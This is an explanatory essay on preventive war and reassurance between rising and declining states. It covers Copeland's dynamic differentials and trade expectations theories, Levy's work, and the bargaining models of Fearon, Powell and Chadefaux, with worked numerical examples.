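# Whether rising powers can reassure declining states and avert preventive war

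## What is preventive war, and what would a declining state need to be reassured about?

A preventive war is one that a state starts to avoid facing a stronger rival later. Its leaders expect their power to fall relative to the rival's, and they prefer fighting now to a worse fight, or a series of forced concessions, in the future. Political scientists call such a state the declining state and its rival the rising state. These terms describe relative power, so a declining state may still be the stronger of the two, and its economy and army may still be growing, as long as its leaders expect the rival's to grow faster.

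Jack Levy, in *Preventive War* (2011), sums up the reasoning as "better now than later". He argues that leaders of a declining state fear losing bargaining leverage, facing escalating demands as the rival grows, and risking a later war in worse circumstances. These fears matter more than the particular quarrel between the two states. In a preemptive war, by contrast, a state believes that an attack is imminent and strikes to gain the advantage of the first blow, though it would rather avoid war. A state considering preventive war may face no threat of attack for years, which is why it wants to fight soon.

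Germany in 1914 is the usual example. Levy writes that German military leaders were confident they could win a war against Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917, once Russia had completed its army reforms and modernised its railways, they might not be able to win a two-front war against Russia and its ally France. They wanted war before then, and they insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that it would be blamed. Historians still dispute how much this fear explains Germany's decision.

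Levy prefers the term "preventive motive", because most wars have several causes and he can think of no case in which the motive alone was sufficient. Declining states often do not fight. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to stop them from building nuclear weapons. A declining state can look for allies, rearm or revive its economy. It can also retrench, which means cutting the cost of its foreign policy by giving up commitments. *To Escape the Thucydides Trap, Washington Must Prioritize* (Parham 2023) cites research by Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent in which retrenchment was more common than preventive war. A rising state that wants peace therefore has to keep war from looking like its rival's best option, but it does not have to eliminate the preventive motive, which is only one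 pressure among several.

Reassurance covers words, acts or arrangements meant to convince another state that the sender will not exploit or attack it later. A Toda Peace Institute brief on the Korean Peninsula summarizes the message as "I mean you no harm". It also quotes a broader definition by the political scientist Janice Stein, which includes any strategy that adversaries can use to make the threat or use of force less likely. The brief distinguishes reassurance from coercive assurance, the promise made alongside a threat that no harm will follow if the other state complies. A rising state that offers reassurance is asking its rival to wait, not to comply with a demand.

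A clear and credible display of benign intentions works well when one state has misread another, but less well when a declining state has read its rival's present intentions correctly and worries about what they will be in twenty years. Some accounts of reassurance understate this difficulty. A Toda Peace Institute report on relations between the United States and China, for example, starts from the assumption that wars often result from miscalculation, so that such a display lowers the risk.

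### Copeland's theory of decline and war

The most developed theory of when decline leads to war is Dale Copeland's, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000). Copeland was responding in part to hegemonic stability theory, which holds that wars between great powers begin when a rising challenger draws level with the leading state and attacks to claim the status and rewards denied to it. He objects that a state has no reason to attack while it is still rising, because it can make the same gains more easily by waiting, even if it wants prestige more than security. A declining state has a reason to hurry because its position is getting worse, and Copeland argues that declining powers brought on both World Wars and seven earlier major wars. He defines a major war as one that draws in all the great powers, is fought at the highest intensity, and may destroy some of them.

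Copeland calls his account dynamic differentials theory. The "differential" is the gap in military power between great powers, and it is "dynamic" because leaders consider both the present gap and how they expect it to change. He makes three main claims. The state most likely to begin a major war is the dominant military power that has started to decline. How dominant it must be depends on the number of great powers. If there are several, it needs marked military superiority because it may have to fight many of them, but if there are only two, a state that is merely equal, or even somewhat weaker, may attack. War also becomes more likely when leaders see the decline as both deep and inevitable.

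The third claim is why Copeland separates military power from economic power and from what he calls potential power. In a Chinese-language review, *对大战起源的另一种现实主义解读* (2002), Wei Zongyou explains economic power as total economic activity, and potential power as the stock of people, raw materials, technology, education and undeveloped land that a state could eventually turn into output. If a state leads in military power but trails badly in the other two, as Germany did against Russia, its leaders will expect to lose their military lead whatever they do. Leaders of a state whose economy and technology are stagnating relative to others will expect the same. Leaders can hope to reverse a setback in an arms race or in alliance politics, so Copeland expects that kind of decline to produce hard-line policies and crises, but seldom a deliberate war.

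War is only the most extreme of a declining state's options. Graduate students' notes on the book, archived as Wikisum's *Copeland*, list five, from softest to hardest: accommodate the rival, do nothing, contain and deter it, start a crisis, or start a war. Leaders are supposed to choose whichever gives the state the highest expected probability of survival. They first consider the current military balance, and how deep and how likely decline would be without strong action. They then consider how far a hard-line policy would arrest the decline, how much it would raise the risk of stumbling into a major war, and how likely the other state is to attack later if it keeps rising. Containment or a crisis will often be preferable to war because either may halt the decline at less risk. The deeper and more certain the decline, the more risk leaders will accept.

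A rising state can influence several of these estimates. Reassurance works mainly by lowering the declining state's estimates of how far it will fall and how likely a later attack is. The rising state could also make an immediate war less attractive by arming heavily now, but that is deterrence, and the additional arms would deepen the decline its rival fears.

A simplified calculation shows how these two interact. Let *p* be the declining state's chance of surviving a war begun now, *q* the chance that the rival attacks later, and *s* the chance of surviving that later war. If the state can only fight now or wait, and is certain to survive if the rival never attacks, then waiting gives it a survival chance of 1 − *q*(1 − *s*). Waiting is the better choice as long as this chance is larger than *p*.

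Suppose *p* is 70%, and decline would leave the state with only a 30% chance (*s*) of surviving a later war. It should wait if it thinks the chance of a later attack is below about 43%. That limit drops to about 33% if a deeper decline would reduce *s* to 10%, and rises to 75% if a shallower one would leave *s* at 60%. Once *s* reaches 70%, the state gains nothing by fighting now, even if it is certain that the attack will come. These figures are invented, but the same relationship holds for other values. A rising state can therefore remove the motive for preventive war by limiting the other's decline tightly enough, even if it convinces no one of its good intentions. If it relies on its good intentions alone, it has to be more convincing the faster it grows.

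Copeland's own view leaves little room for the second route. He assumes that states always remain uncertain about one another's future intentions, so *q* never falls to zero, and he bases his predictions on power and its trends. Wei applies the theory to China and concludes that, after another decade or two of rapid Chinese growth, whether the United States turned to containment would depend less on Chinese goodwill than on how deep and irreversible American leaders judged their own decline to be, and on the risks of a hard line. This forecast is discouraging for a state that hopes to reassure others by behaving well, but it concerns containment, and a declining state needs stronger grounds to start a war.

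Levy also treats power shifts as primary, but he gives expected intentions more weight. He argues that a preventive response becomes more likely when leaders expect the rival to use its new strength to wage war or to extract concessions by threatening it. His example is Israel after Egypt bought Czech arms in 1955. The purchase alarmed Israeli leaders more than the weapons alone would have, because they already believed that a second round of war was inevitable and had failed to obtain arms from France or the United States.

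### Strength, aims and access

A declining state may want reassurance about how strong its rival will become, what the rival will want once it is strong, or what access to trade and resources the rival will allow. Writers on the subject tend to focus on one of these.

Copeland's 2000 book is mainly about strength. Levy's earlier article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), also starts with strength, in the form of the rate of military decline and the margin of future inferiority, but adds the probability of a future war, which depends partly on aims. Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) focuses on aims. It presents a formal theory in which trustworthy states can prove themselves through costly signals, acts that an untrustworthy state would be less willing to risk. Joshua Shifrinson asks when rising states turn to predation, meaning efforts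 to weaken a declining state further, and when they support it. Copeland's later work is about trade expectations, the beliefs leaders hold about their future access to markets, materials and investment. A reviewer in an H-Diplo | ISSF roundtable on his *Economic Interdependence and War* finds the basic argument sensible but doubts parts of the theory and the research design.

A state that promises to limit its forces may still intend to use the forces it keeps. The promise may also fail to limit the state's strength, because strength has many components and a limit usually covers only some of them. In the mid-1930s, Levy notes, France most feared the growth of the German army, while Britain worried about German air power. In 1904, Japan saw Russia gaining on it through the completion of the trans-Siberian railway, a larger Far Eastern fleet and the fortification of Port Arthur. A Russian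 pledge to stop enlarging the fleet would not have covered the fortress or the railway, and it was the railway that would let Russia use its power in East Asia.

A rising state's good intentions do not limit its power. It may sincerely want nothing from its rival today, and the rival may believe it, but leaders change their minds and cannot bind their successors. The stronger the state becomes, the more a change of mind would harm the rival. Philipp Fuerst's dissertation, *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts* (2010), records the widespread view that a key reason for preventive wars is that rising states cannot commit to leaving their gains in power unused, for instance by never reopening a border question. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can arise even when neither side is lying.

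Peaceful aims do not guarantee access either. A government with no intention of attacking anyone can close its markets for domestic reasons and seriously damage a state that depends on them. As Levy summarises it, Copeland traces the Japanese attack on the United States in 1941 back to restrictive trade policies that governments adopted because of the Depression. Japanese leaders expected these policies to cut them off from resources they badly needed, foresaw economic and military decline, and chose a desperate war as the lesser evil. In terms of the calculation above, losing access lowers a state's chance of survival even if no attack ever comes, and it also makes any later war harder to survive.

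Even with secure access to resources, Japan would not have known how strong the United States would become. Levy describes Japanese leaders as troubled both by their shortage of resources and by their inability to keep pace with American economic power. A firm guarantee of supplies would have addressed the first worry, but the American economy would still have been growing faster than Japan's.

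## Why can a promise of restraint fail even when neither side is deceived?

The prospect of decline explains why a state might want to fight early, but not why the two sides fail to reach a deal. War destroys things they could have divided between them, and a rising state has good reason to avoid war while it is still weak. It could make concessions now and promise more later, which would leave both sides better off than war would. Fearon (1995) complains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that accounts of preventive war typically do not address what stops states from striking such a bargain. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan 2025) reports that political scientists once thought of war as a pursuit of victory but now think of it as a failure of bargaining, and that widely used textbooks have adopted the newer view.

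Fearon gives two main reasons why rational leaders might fail to agree. They may have private information about their forces or resolve and reasons to bluff about it, or they may face a commitment problem, because no authority above the two states can make either keep its word. Fearon treats preventive war as a commitment problem. In his model, the states have no secrets from each other and their motives never change, so clearing up misunderstandings would not help.

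Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that disputes over things states cannot divide, such as a throne, are also commitment problems. Two states could settle such a dispute by drawing lots, giving each side the same chance of winning as a war would, without the destruction, if each could trust the other to accept a loss.

### A model with two periods

A two-period model is enough to show how the problem arises. Suppose a declining state and a rising state divide a stake worth 1 in each period, such as the revenue from a disputed territory. The declining state would win a war with probability *p1* in the first period and *p2* in the second. Whoever wins a war in the first period takes the whole stake in both periods. The war costs the declining state *cD* and the rising state *cR*. Fighting in the first period is therefore worth 2*p1* − *cD* to the declining state.

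If the declining state waits, the rising state can hand over the entire stake in the first period, which is worth 1. In the second period the rising state could get 1 − *p2* − *cR* by fighting, and it will not settle for less. That leaves at most *p2* + *cR* for the declining state, so the best peace it can expect is worth 1 + *p2* + *cR*. If war now is worth more than this, no believable offer can prevent it. War is therefore unavoidable when

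2*p1* − *p2* − (*cD* + *cR*) > 1.

Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls from 80% to 30%, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. War now is worth 1.5 to the declining state, while peace is worth at most 1.4, so it fights.

The rising state can expect only 0.3 from the war, and the two states together lose 0.2. Suppose they agreed instead that the declining state would receive 1 now and 0.6 later. It would then have 1.6 and the rising state 0.4, so each would be 0.1 better off than if they fought. The rising state would sign such an agreement in the first period. But in the second, it would be keeping 0.4 when it could get 0.6 by fighting, so it would demand better terms. The declining state foresees this, so it refuses the agreement and attacks.

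In this model, the declining state attacks now to avoid a peace on bad terms later, not because it expects the rising state to attack. There is no war in the second period, because the weaker side prefers to give way. A promise never to attack, even if believed, therefore does not remove the motive for preventive war unless the declining state also believes that the rising state will not use its strength to bargain harder.

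The figure of 1.4 is also a best case, because it assumes that the declining state gets the best terms the rising state would tolerate. In Fearon's model, the rising state sets the terms and concedes only what the declining state could get by fighting. Here that is 0.2 in the second period, so peace is worth 1.2 to the declining state.

### Three ways to prevent the war

One remedy is slower growth. If the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 45%, the left side of the inequality drops to 0.95. The rising state could then get 0.45 by fighting later, so the declining state can hope for as much as 0.55. Peace is then worth up to 1.55 to the declining state, while war is still worth 1.5. The rising state gains as well, because by growing less it avoids the attack and ends up with at least 0.45 instead of the 0.3 it could expect from a war.

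A costlier war can have the same effect. If the combined cost rises from 0.2 to 0.35, the left side is again 0.95. The declining state's own costs make it less eager to fight now, and the rising state's costs make it willing to concede more later. This remedy depends heavily on who sets the terms in the later bargaining. If the rising state does, as in Fearon's model, it will exploit its rival's greater reluctance to fight. A moderate increase in the declining state's costs then lowers the value of war and the value of peace by the same amount, so its incentive to attack stays the same. The rising state's growth would also have to slow more in this case, keeping the declining state's chance of winning at 60% or higher.

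The remaining remedy is an enforceable agreement about the later division. If the declining state could count on 0.5 in the second period instead of 0.4, peace would be worth 1.5 to it, the same as war, and a slightly larger share would make peace better. The rising state would still keep about 0.5, which is more than it would get from war.

If the rising state merely promises the same share, the declining state has no reason to expect more than before. In the second period, the rising state would keep 0.5 under the agreement but could get 0.6 by fighting. It will therefore press for more, and the declining state, which could get only 0.2 from a war, will give in, so it still expects 0.4 at most. The promise is believable only if something makes keeping the agreement better for the rising state than fighting in the second period. In this example, a penalty of more than 0.1 for reopening the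 agreement by force would be enough.

### Large steps and small ones

Powell states the earlier inequality as a more general condition for war. He compares what the rising state could secure by fighting in one round of bargaining with what it could secure by fighting in the next. If the increase is larger than the amount a war would destroy, the states cannot keep the peace. In the example above, the rising state could get 0.3 by fighting now and 0.6 by fighting later, an increase of 0.3, while a war would destroy only 0.2.

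A large fall in power can pass peacefully if it comes in small steps, because the condition concerns the change from one round to the next. For example, the two periods could be split into four shorter rounds, each with a stake of 0.5, with the declining state's chance of winning falling from 80% to 30% in three equal steps. What the rising state could secure by fighting then goes from 0.3 to 0.45 after the first step and falls after that, because there is less left to win. The largest increase is 0.15, less than the 0.2 that a war would destroy. The declining state can now hope for up to 1.55 by waiting, compared with 1.5 from war.

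The declining state loses as much power in total as before. But it keeps most of the stake while it is still strong, and the two sides can adjust the division after each step, so it never has to rely on a promise that the rising state will later have strong reasons to break. This requires time between rounds. Holding more meetings during a sudden collapse would not help, because the declining state could not collect anything between them.

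Powell considers two very patient states that bargain indefinitely, where a war would destroy a fraction *d* of everything they would have divided from then on. The declining state is sure to fight if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than *d*/(1 − *d*) in a single step. That limit is 25 percentage points if a war would destroy a fifth of the stake, and about 11 if it would destroy a tenth. A rising state that cannot avoid overtaking its rival can still lower the risk of war by rising gradually.

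Powell finds the same mechanism behind preemptive war. When striking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which is itself a sudden shift in power. Ceding territory can have a similar effect if the territory makes its owner stronger. Fearon showed in later work that a state will give up such territory bit by bit without fighting, as long as each concession changes the military balance only slightly. Powell adds that if one concession includes a mountain pass or a river line, the balance may shift enough to cause a war.

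He also describes a route to war that involves no shift in power. Deterrence costs money every year, and a state may decide that one war would be cheaper than guarding against its rival for ever. In the simplest version of his model, at least one side prefers to fight if the two sides' arms consume a larger share of their resources than a war would destroy. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". The United States did not attack, but his letter suggests that a rising state can also reassure its rival by reducing what the rival must spend on defence.

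### Bargaining over power itself

In the models above, the rising state can give away territory or money, but its future power is fixed. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, finds this implausible, because states often negotiate over the number of their weapons or the position of their troops. He adds such negotiations to a model with two periods and proves that war then never occurs, however large or rapid the shift would have been. The rising state gives up enough capability now to keep its later demands modest, so it does not have to promise anything about how it will use its power. In the example above, it would give up enough to leave its rival at least a 40% chance of winning later.

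Chadefaux gives several historical examples. In the eighteenth century the French foreign minister Choiseul kept France's navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. After the First World War the United States was overtaking Britain economically and had announced plans to build a navy "second to none", but at the Washington conference of 1922 it accepted limits on its fleet, under a treaty that led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951 France, West Germany and other states placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority. This let the German economy grow but made it harder for Germany to turn that growth into arms without France noticing.

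These cases show that states bargain over power, but not that war would otherwise have followed, and many historians would doubt that it would have in the British and American case. Chadefaux also argues that such bargains are more common than they look, because states often restrain themselves in anticipation of how others would react, which leaves no negotiation on record. That may well be true, but it makes his argument hard to test, since almost any peaceful shift in power could count as evidence for it.

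In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises an article he wrote with Alexandre Debs that gives this self-restraint a firmer basis. They argue that economic growth rarely causes large, rapid shifts in power, and that most such shifts come from a state's own military investments. If rivals can see what a state is building, it does not start a dangerous programme because it knows they would attack. Preventive war therefore requires uncertainty about what the state is building. Agreements to limit arms likewise reassure a rival only if it can check that the other side is complying.

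A state may also be unable to give up the right amount of power. It cannot hand over its soldiers' morale, training or experience. Chadefaux does not think this matters much, because such qualities mainly add to the value of material forces, which a state can reduce. He takes indivisible capabilities, such as a state's first nuclear weapon, more seriously. If the state gives the weapon up, it may become weak enough to fear its rival's future demands, but if it keeps the weapon, the rival may still prefer war.

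Economic growth is even harder to bargain over, because it makes a state both richer and stronger. A rising state can scrap its ships and still have an economy that will build more later. To reassure its rival about its future strength, it would have to give up some prosperity. Chadefaux suggests that China might be unwilling to slow its growth for its neighbours' sake.

Chadefaux shows that war can return in this situation if the two states grow at very different rates and the declining state is more patient than the rising one. The declining state asks for a large concession now to protect its future position. The rising state could recover the loss as it grew, but it cares too little about the future to make the concession. Chadefaux speculates that autocrats are more patient than democratic leaders, which would make a declining autocracy and a rising democracy the most dangerous pair,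 though he admits that nobody can observe this kind of patience directly. Third parties and domestic politics can also make bargains over power too difficult to reach.

### Making victory worth less

A rising state that cannot limit its power may still be able to reduce what its rival would gain by winning. Liu and Wen, in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, model a rising state that deliberately keeps a trade barrier in place, which makes the shared market smaller. They assume that the barrier would remain after a war, whereas in peacetime the rising state can remove it once the shift in power is over. The war in their model is mainly a trade war, in which the declining state uses tariffs or embargoes to secure its economic dominance, although they note that the mathematics would also fit a military war.

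Using the earlier figures, suppose the barrier reduces the stake from 1 to 0.8. If the declining state fights now, it has an 80% chance of winning 0.8 in each period, which is worth 1.18 after the cost of the war. If it waits, it can receive the whole 0.8 now and 0.4 after the barrier has gone, a total of 1.2, so it prefers to wait. The rising state gives up 0.2 of trade but ends up with about 0.6, twice what it could expect from a war.

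The arrangement works only if the barrier reduces the gains from war enough to deter the declining state, and if the rising state prefers a peace with poor trade to removing the barrier and facing a war over a larger market. Liu and Wen apply the argument to China. Before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, they argue, trade barriers limited what the United States could gain from a trade war. China's entry removed many of them, enlarged the market and sped up the shift in power, and in 2018 the United States began a trade war. The sequence fits their model, but it is weak evidence that the barriers had kept the peace. Liu and Wen also describe a Chinese government that had become more assertive and a United States that had less to lose from confrontation, and either change would have made a trade war more likely whether or not the barriers remained.

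A declining state might also restrict trade itself, to slow its rival's growth. This is closer to what Peter Schram calls "hassling" than to the trade barrier in Liu and Wen's model, which does not affect the shift in power. As Liu and Wen summarise Schram's work, a declining state can avoid a full preventive war by starting low-level conflicts that slow the shift.

Colin Krainin and colleagues find that access to capital markets can solve the commitment problem. In the original example, the declining state attacks because its rival can offer only 1 in the first period and its promise of more later is not credible. If the rising state could borrow a little over 0.1 against its future share and pay that to the declining state immediately, the declining state would do better to accept than to attack, whether or not it trusted the promise.

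### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that each side knows the other's aims and strength. In real disputes, a declining state is usually also unsure what its rival will want, which may make it more fearful or more hopeful than it should be. The 1904 war between Russia and Japan shows how shifting power and misjudgement can combine. Japanese leaders feared Russia's growing strength, but Fearon emphasises that Russian leaders refused to compromise because they thought Japan too weak to attack, and that Japan could not correct them without revealing its plans.

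More information can make war more likely. British leaders made larger and larger concessions to Germany in the 1930s while they were uncertain how far Hitler would go. Powell points out that they moved towards war as they became more confident that they understood him, because they concluded that he wanted more than they would ever concede.

The model also includes only two states, each acting as a single person would. A third state might enforce an agreement between them. It might also make agreement harder, because a rising state that limits its forces to reassure one rival may leave itself exposed to another. Leaders' interests may also differ from their country's. Powell shows that a government may choose a war that leaves the country worse off if winning would improve the government's chances of staying in power.

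The assumption that the winner keeps everything does the most to make war attractive. But a defeated rival may recover, as Germany did after 1918, and a victory that only delays its rise is worth less than 2*p1* − *cD*. In the original example, the declining state would fight only if victory secured at least seven-eighths of the second-period stake. If its defeated rival could win back a quarter of that stake, war now would be worth 1.3 while the best peace would still be worth 1.4, so the declining state would do better to wait.

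## What does Copeland's later work say about expectations of the future?

A declining state also has trouble guessing its rival's aims because the government whose aims matter most may not exist yet. Copeland took up this problem after *The Origins of Major War*, first in two articles about theories of international politics and then in two books about trade. In the books, leaders must also guess whether other states will keep trading with them.

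### Present goodwill and future aims

In 2000 Copeland reviewed *Social Theory of International Politics* by Alexander Wendt, a leading constructivist. Constructivists believe shared ideas shape what states want and power explains less than realists claim. Wendt argued that states learn their roles from the way others treat them, so rivals that make enough cooperative gestures may stop being rivals. If he is right, reassurance can change what a state wants as well as what it believes.

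In the review, which reappears as a chapter of Guzzini and Leander's *Constructivism and International Relations* (2005), Copeland objects that Wendt neglects uncertainty, and distinguishes two kinds. The first concerns the present: a state that cooperates may be peaceful or may be hiding aggressive aims, and states have good reasons to deceive one another. The second concerns the future, and remains even when a state correctly judges that its rival wants only security, because the rival "might change its spots later on".

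Copeland takes this second point from constructivism. Many constructivists stress that domestic politics can change a state's aims, whatever other states do. Copeland replies that, if so, diplomacy has only a limited effect on what a rival becomes, and a prudent leader has to consider what the rival could do if it turned aggressive after gaining the upper hand. Years of friendly diplomacy are good evidence about the government that conducted it but much weaker evidence about its successors.

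Copeland (2011) returned to the subject in a critique of Charles Glaser's rationalist theory, which explains a state's choices by its material situation, its information about an adversary's motives, and its own motives (security or greed). Copeland argued that the theory's own rationalist foundation could be used to limit how widely it applies. The article's title refers to "the problem of the future", which became a central theme of his *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015).

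McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, debate that book with Copeland. Richard Maass, one of the reviewers, lists Copeland's reasons why a trading partner might turn hostile once it is stronger: a change of heart, a change of leadership, or the depletion of its own resources. Depletion is the least obvious. A state with the same leaders and the same wish for security may run short of a material it used to produce at home and begin to covet another state's.

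Copeland still held this view in *A World Safe for Commerce* (2024). City Journal's review of the book, *How Commerce Drives Foreign Policy*, quotes him as saying that it is very hard to know an adversary's present motives, "let alone what it will be like ten or fifteen years from now".

Present goodwill is still some evidence of future intentions. Copeland rejects the view, which he attributes to John Mearsheimer, that states must assume the worst about the future. In his theory, leaders weigh probabilities. Goodwill should count for more when the period of danger is near. A declining state that will be vulnerable in three years and expects to recover by the tenth can learn a good deal from its rival's present government, while a state that expects to be weaker permanently can learn much less. Models of costly signals therefore have to address the possibility that a rival's intentions will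 change, as well as the older objection that the rival may be lying about them.

### How trade enters the calculation

Copeland thinks either side can be right in the long dispute over whether trade prevents war, depending on whether leaders expect trade to continue. Liberals argue that trade prevents war because fighting would interrupt profitable business. Realists reply that trade makes a state vulnerable, and that a vulnerable state may use force to secure what it needs.

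Copeland gives the example of two great powers, X and Y, that have no trade with each other and economies of 100 each. Trade raises Y's economy to 110. But Y now specialises and relies on X for things it no longer makes or finds at home, so if X cut off trade, Y's economy would fall to 85. To measure Y's dependence, liberals would count only the 10 it gained from trade, and realists only the 15 by which it would fall below its starting point. Copeland adds the two to get 25. X gains 7 from trade and would fall to 95 if trade were cut off, so its dependence is only 12.

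War becomes a danger when a state depends on trade and doubts that it will continue. To extend the example, suppose Y could seize supplies of its own by force, leaving it with an economy of 95 after the cost of fighting. If Y is sure that trade will continue, peace is worth 110, so it has no reason to use force. If it is sure of being cut off, peace is worth only 85. Y does better to keep the peace as long as it puts the chance of continued trade above 40%. X would gain nothing by using force in this way, because it would have an economy of 95 even if trade ended.

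Copeland assumes that leaders care about losing markets or materials because of the effect on their state's security, and that they ignore the welfare of particular groups and even their own hold on office. A smaller economy will eventually support a weaker army, so a state that expects such a loss foresees military decline and, as in the 2000 book, accepts more risk to prevent it.

Patrick Shea, another reviewer in McAllister and colleagues, objects that Y's losses would be temporary. After a cut-off, Y could return to 100 by producing things for itself again. Copeland answers that Y's rivals would keep growing. If Y needs five years to recover, and other powers have by then grown to between 115 and 130, Y has declined in the sense that matters for war. He argues that Japan's leaders saw their position this way in 1941. They thought Japan might eventually recover from the loss of American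 oil, but by then the United States and the Soviet Union, which had their own oil, would have overtaken it in regional military power.

Present levels of trade can therefore be a poor guide to what leaders expect. Germany traded heavily in the years before 1914, but Copeland argues that its leaders had reason to think others were preparing to shut it out. The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, traded little in the early 1970s but expected to trade more.

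Morelli and Sonno (2017), in *On Economic Interdependence and War*, list six developments that, in Copeland's account, can make X a less reliable partner:

- Y's relations with other great powers;
- unrest in a small state that both X and Y need, which leads one of them to intervene;
- another great power's action against a third party, which forces X to respond;
- X's fear of Y's economic growth;
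- the depletion of X's own raw materials;
- a legislature in X that rejects the government's trade policy.

Only the fourth is directly about Y's rise. X may break a promise of access because of a crisis elsewhere, a depleted mine or a vote it did not control, even if it is not hostile to Y. Y's leaders have to consider all of these when they estimate how likely trade is to last.

### The cost of firmness

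X has a difficult choice too, because trade usually benefits Y more and so helps a rival catch up. Copeland thinks X accepts this because Y's dependence gives X leverage to ask for moderate behaviour as long as Y wants the trade to continue. But if Y grows too fast, X will be tempted to restrict trade, or to bring more of the world's markets under its own influence before Y can.

Either step protects X's position but gives Y a reason to expect worse. Y may then look for supplies that X cannot cut off, perhaps by building a navy or taking control of a weaker neighbour. X responds by restricting trade further. Copeland calls this a trade-security spiral, and it can begin even when neither side has aggressive aims. Each government can cite the other's last move as proof that its own was necessary. American controls on the export of advanced chips to China raise the same difficulty.

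Never being firm is also risky, since a state that doesn't protect its access may lose it to others. Responsible Statecraft's *Why great powers fight, and why they cooperate* quotes Copeland's view that this tension is "baked into the DNA of modern great power politics". His 2024 book builds his theory, which he now calls dynamic realism, around this tension. The theory holds that states lean towards softer policies when they expect trade to grow and add to their power, and when they have few chances to expand their economic sphere without provoking a spiral. They turn to harder policies when they expect restrictions to cause decline and judge decline more dangerous than a spiral.

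The book also deals with a weakness in the earlier example of X and Y. Maass had pointed out that most of Copeland's historical cases were about competition for third regions, such as Manchuria or the Middle East, rather than trade between two rivals. As Nathaniel Smith explains in a review for the Independent Institute, the 2024 version divides the world into three realms: a great power's own allies, neutral states, and its rival's closest partners. The power's expectations about future trade and investment in the second and third realms matter most.

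On this account, a state can worsen a rival's expectations of future trade without changing the trade between them. Copeland applies the idea to the American war with Spain in 1898. European powers were dividing up Africa and China, and American leaders feared being shut out of these regions. That fear, together with a renewed civil war in Cuba, led President McKinley to look for harbours and coaling stations abroad. Spain was hardly the main threat to American trade, so the state that suffers from another's pessimism may not be the one that caused it.

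### Judging what kind of state a rival will become

Copeland's 2000 book gave little weight to a rival's character, but his later work gives more weight to leaders' judgements of it. Smith describes a scheme in which leaders ask whether the rival is rational and whether it puts security first or wants something else, such as glory or the spread of an ideology. The answers give four types of state, and leaders ask both questions about the future as well as the present.

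These judgements affect policy by changing trade expectations. If Y's leaders think that X is becoming less rational, or more interested in glory, they expect it to be a less reliable trading partner, so they adopt tougher policies. X may respond in kind, which seems to confirm their suspicions.

The evidence for such judgements is often ambiguous. China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of infrastructure and trade links abroad, might look like a bid for dominance, but Copeland argues that a China interested only in security would also have reason to build it, because every great power has an incentive to expand its influence in neutral markets. He also suggests that Chinese actions that seem to be about glory may be attempts to halt a loss of ideological support at home.

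City Journal notes a further uncertainty in Copeland's account of China. Its leaders may have adopted a harder line because they fear that their commercial position is starting to decline, or because they think the United States can no longer restrain them. These explanations call for different responses, since an offer of better trade prospects would ease a fear of decline but might strike leaders who think the United States is weak as further proof. Copeland does not claim to know which explanation is right. He considers futures in which China's economy overtakes the American one and others in which it levels off, and asks in each case what type of state China would have become.

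### The forty case periods

To test trade expectations theory, Copeland tried to cover nearly every important case between 1790 and 1991 in which great powers moved towards war or a crisis, or brought a long rivalry to a dramatic end. He divided the history into forty "case periods". In his reply to reviewers in McAllister and colleagues, he gives three criteria for separating them: a sharp change in great powers' behaviour and the probability of war, the region in dispute, and how independent one conflict was of another. He counts the wars of 1803 to 1815 as one period, because Napoleon's ambitions shaped them all, but divides the Cold War into eleven.

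For each period, Copeland first asked whether economic interdependence played any role in the outcome. If it did, he used documents from the time to judge which theories best explained leaders' decisions. He then recorded the main stakes, the primary and secondary causes, and the overall importance of interdependence. These are one scholar's judgements, made without a fixed scoring rule, though Benjamin Fordham, the most critical of the reviewers, accepts that such a rule might be impractical.

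Copeland concludes that interdependence played a moderate to strong role in thirty of the forty periods. His own theory partly or decisively explains 26, fewer than thirty because trade can matter in ways that have little to do with expectations. That is 65% of the forty periods and 87% of the thirty. Economic realism, his name for the view that dependent states assume the worst and so seize chances to reduce their vulnerability, helps to explain 11, and liberal theory only 3. A period can count for more than one theory.

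Fordham doubts that anyone could examine so many cases properly. He complains that Copeland covers the European wars of 1792 to 1801 in a few sentences, and that he treats China as a great power in its wars with Japan but not in Korea in 1950. Copeland replies that he deliberately wrote little about the ten periods in which trade played a small role, and accepted historians' usual explanations for them. That seems fair, since those periods count against his theory. He adds that leaving out the two wars between China and Japan would raise his score from 65% to about 68%, because he had credited both to rival theories.

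The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Fordham points out that the list omits great powers that stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after their dispute over Venezuela in 1895–96. Morelli and Sonno argue that this biases the test against liberal theory, because if trade prevents conflict, a list of conflicts will leave out the cases where it succeeded. Gartzke (2017), in *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War*, adds that trade may keep states from becoming rivals in the first place.

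Copeland's remedy is to also study the years before each crisis to see whether tension rose as expectations fell. This helps show what changed within a relationship, but it leaves out relationships that never reached a crisis. The figure of thirty out of forty therefore indicates how often trade mattered when relations between great powers changed dramatically, but not how likely a state facing a trade cut-off is to go to war. Estimating that likelihood would require counting the states that were cut off and did nothing.

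Morelli and Sonno also offer some statistical evidence for the liberal view. They measure the share of two countries' combined imports that comes from each other, and find that pairs with a higher share are less likely to enter a military dispute. The relationship is weaker between distant countries. However, they use trade figures from four years earlier, not leaders' expectations. Copeland may therefore underrate the pacifying effect of trade, but the result does not show that he is wrong about expectations.

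Copeland argues that those expectations can't be measured directly, since nobody surveyed the leaders and most of them are dead, so he relies on documents. Gartzke complains that Copeland says too little about how leaders form their beliefs, although his theory depends on those beliefs. Gartzke also suspects that cause and effect may run the other way. States that expect to fight often stop trading, as when the United States discouraged Western trade with the Soviet Union. In such a case hostility causes the poor trade prospects, and reopening markets may not remove the cause of that hostility.

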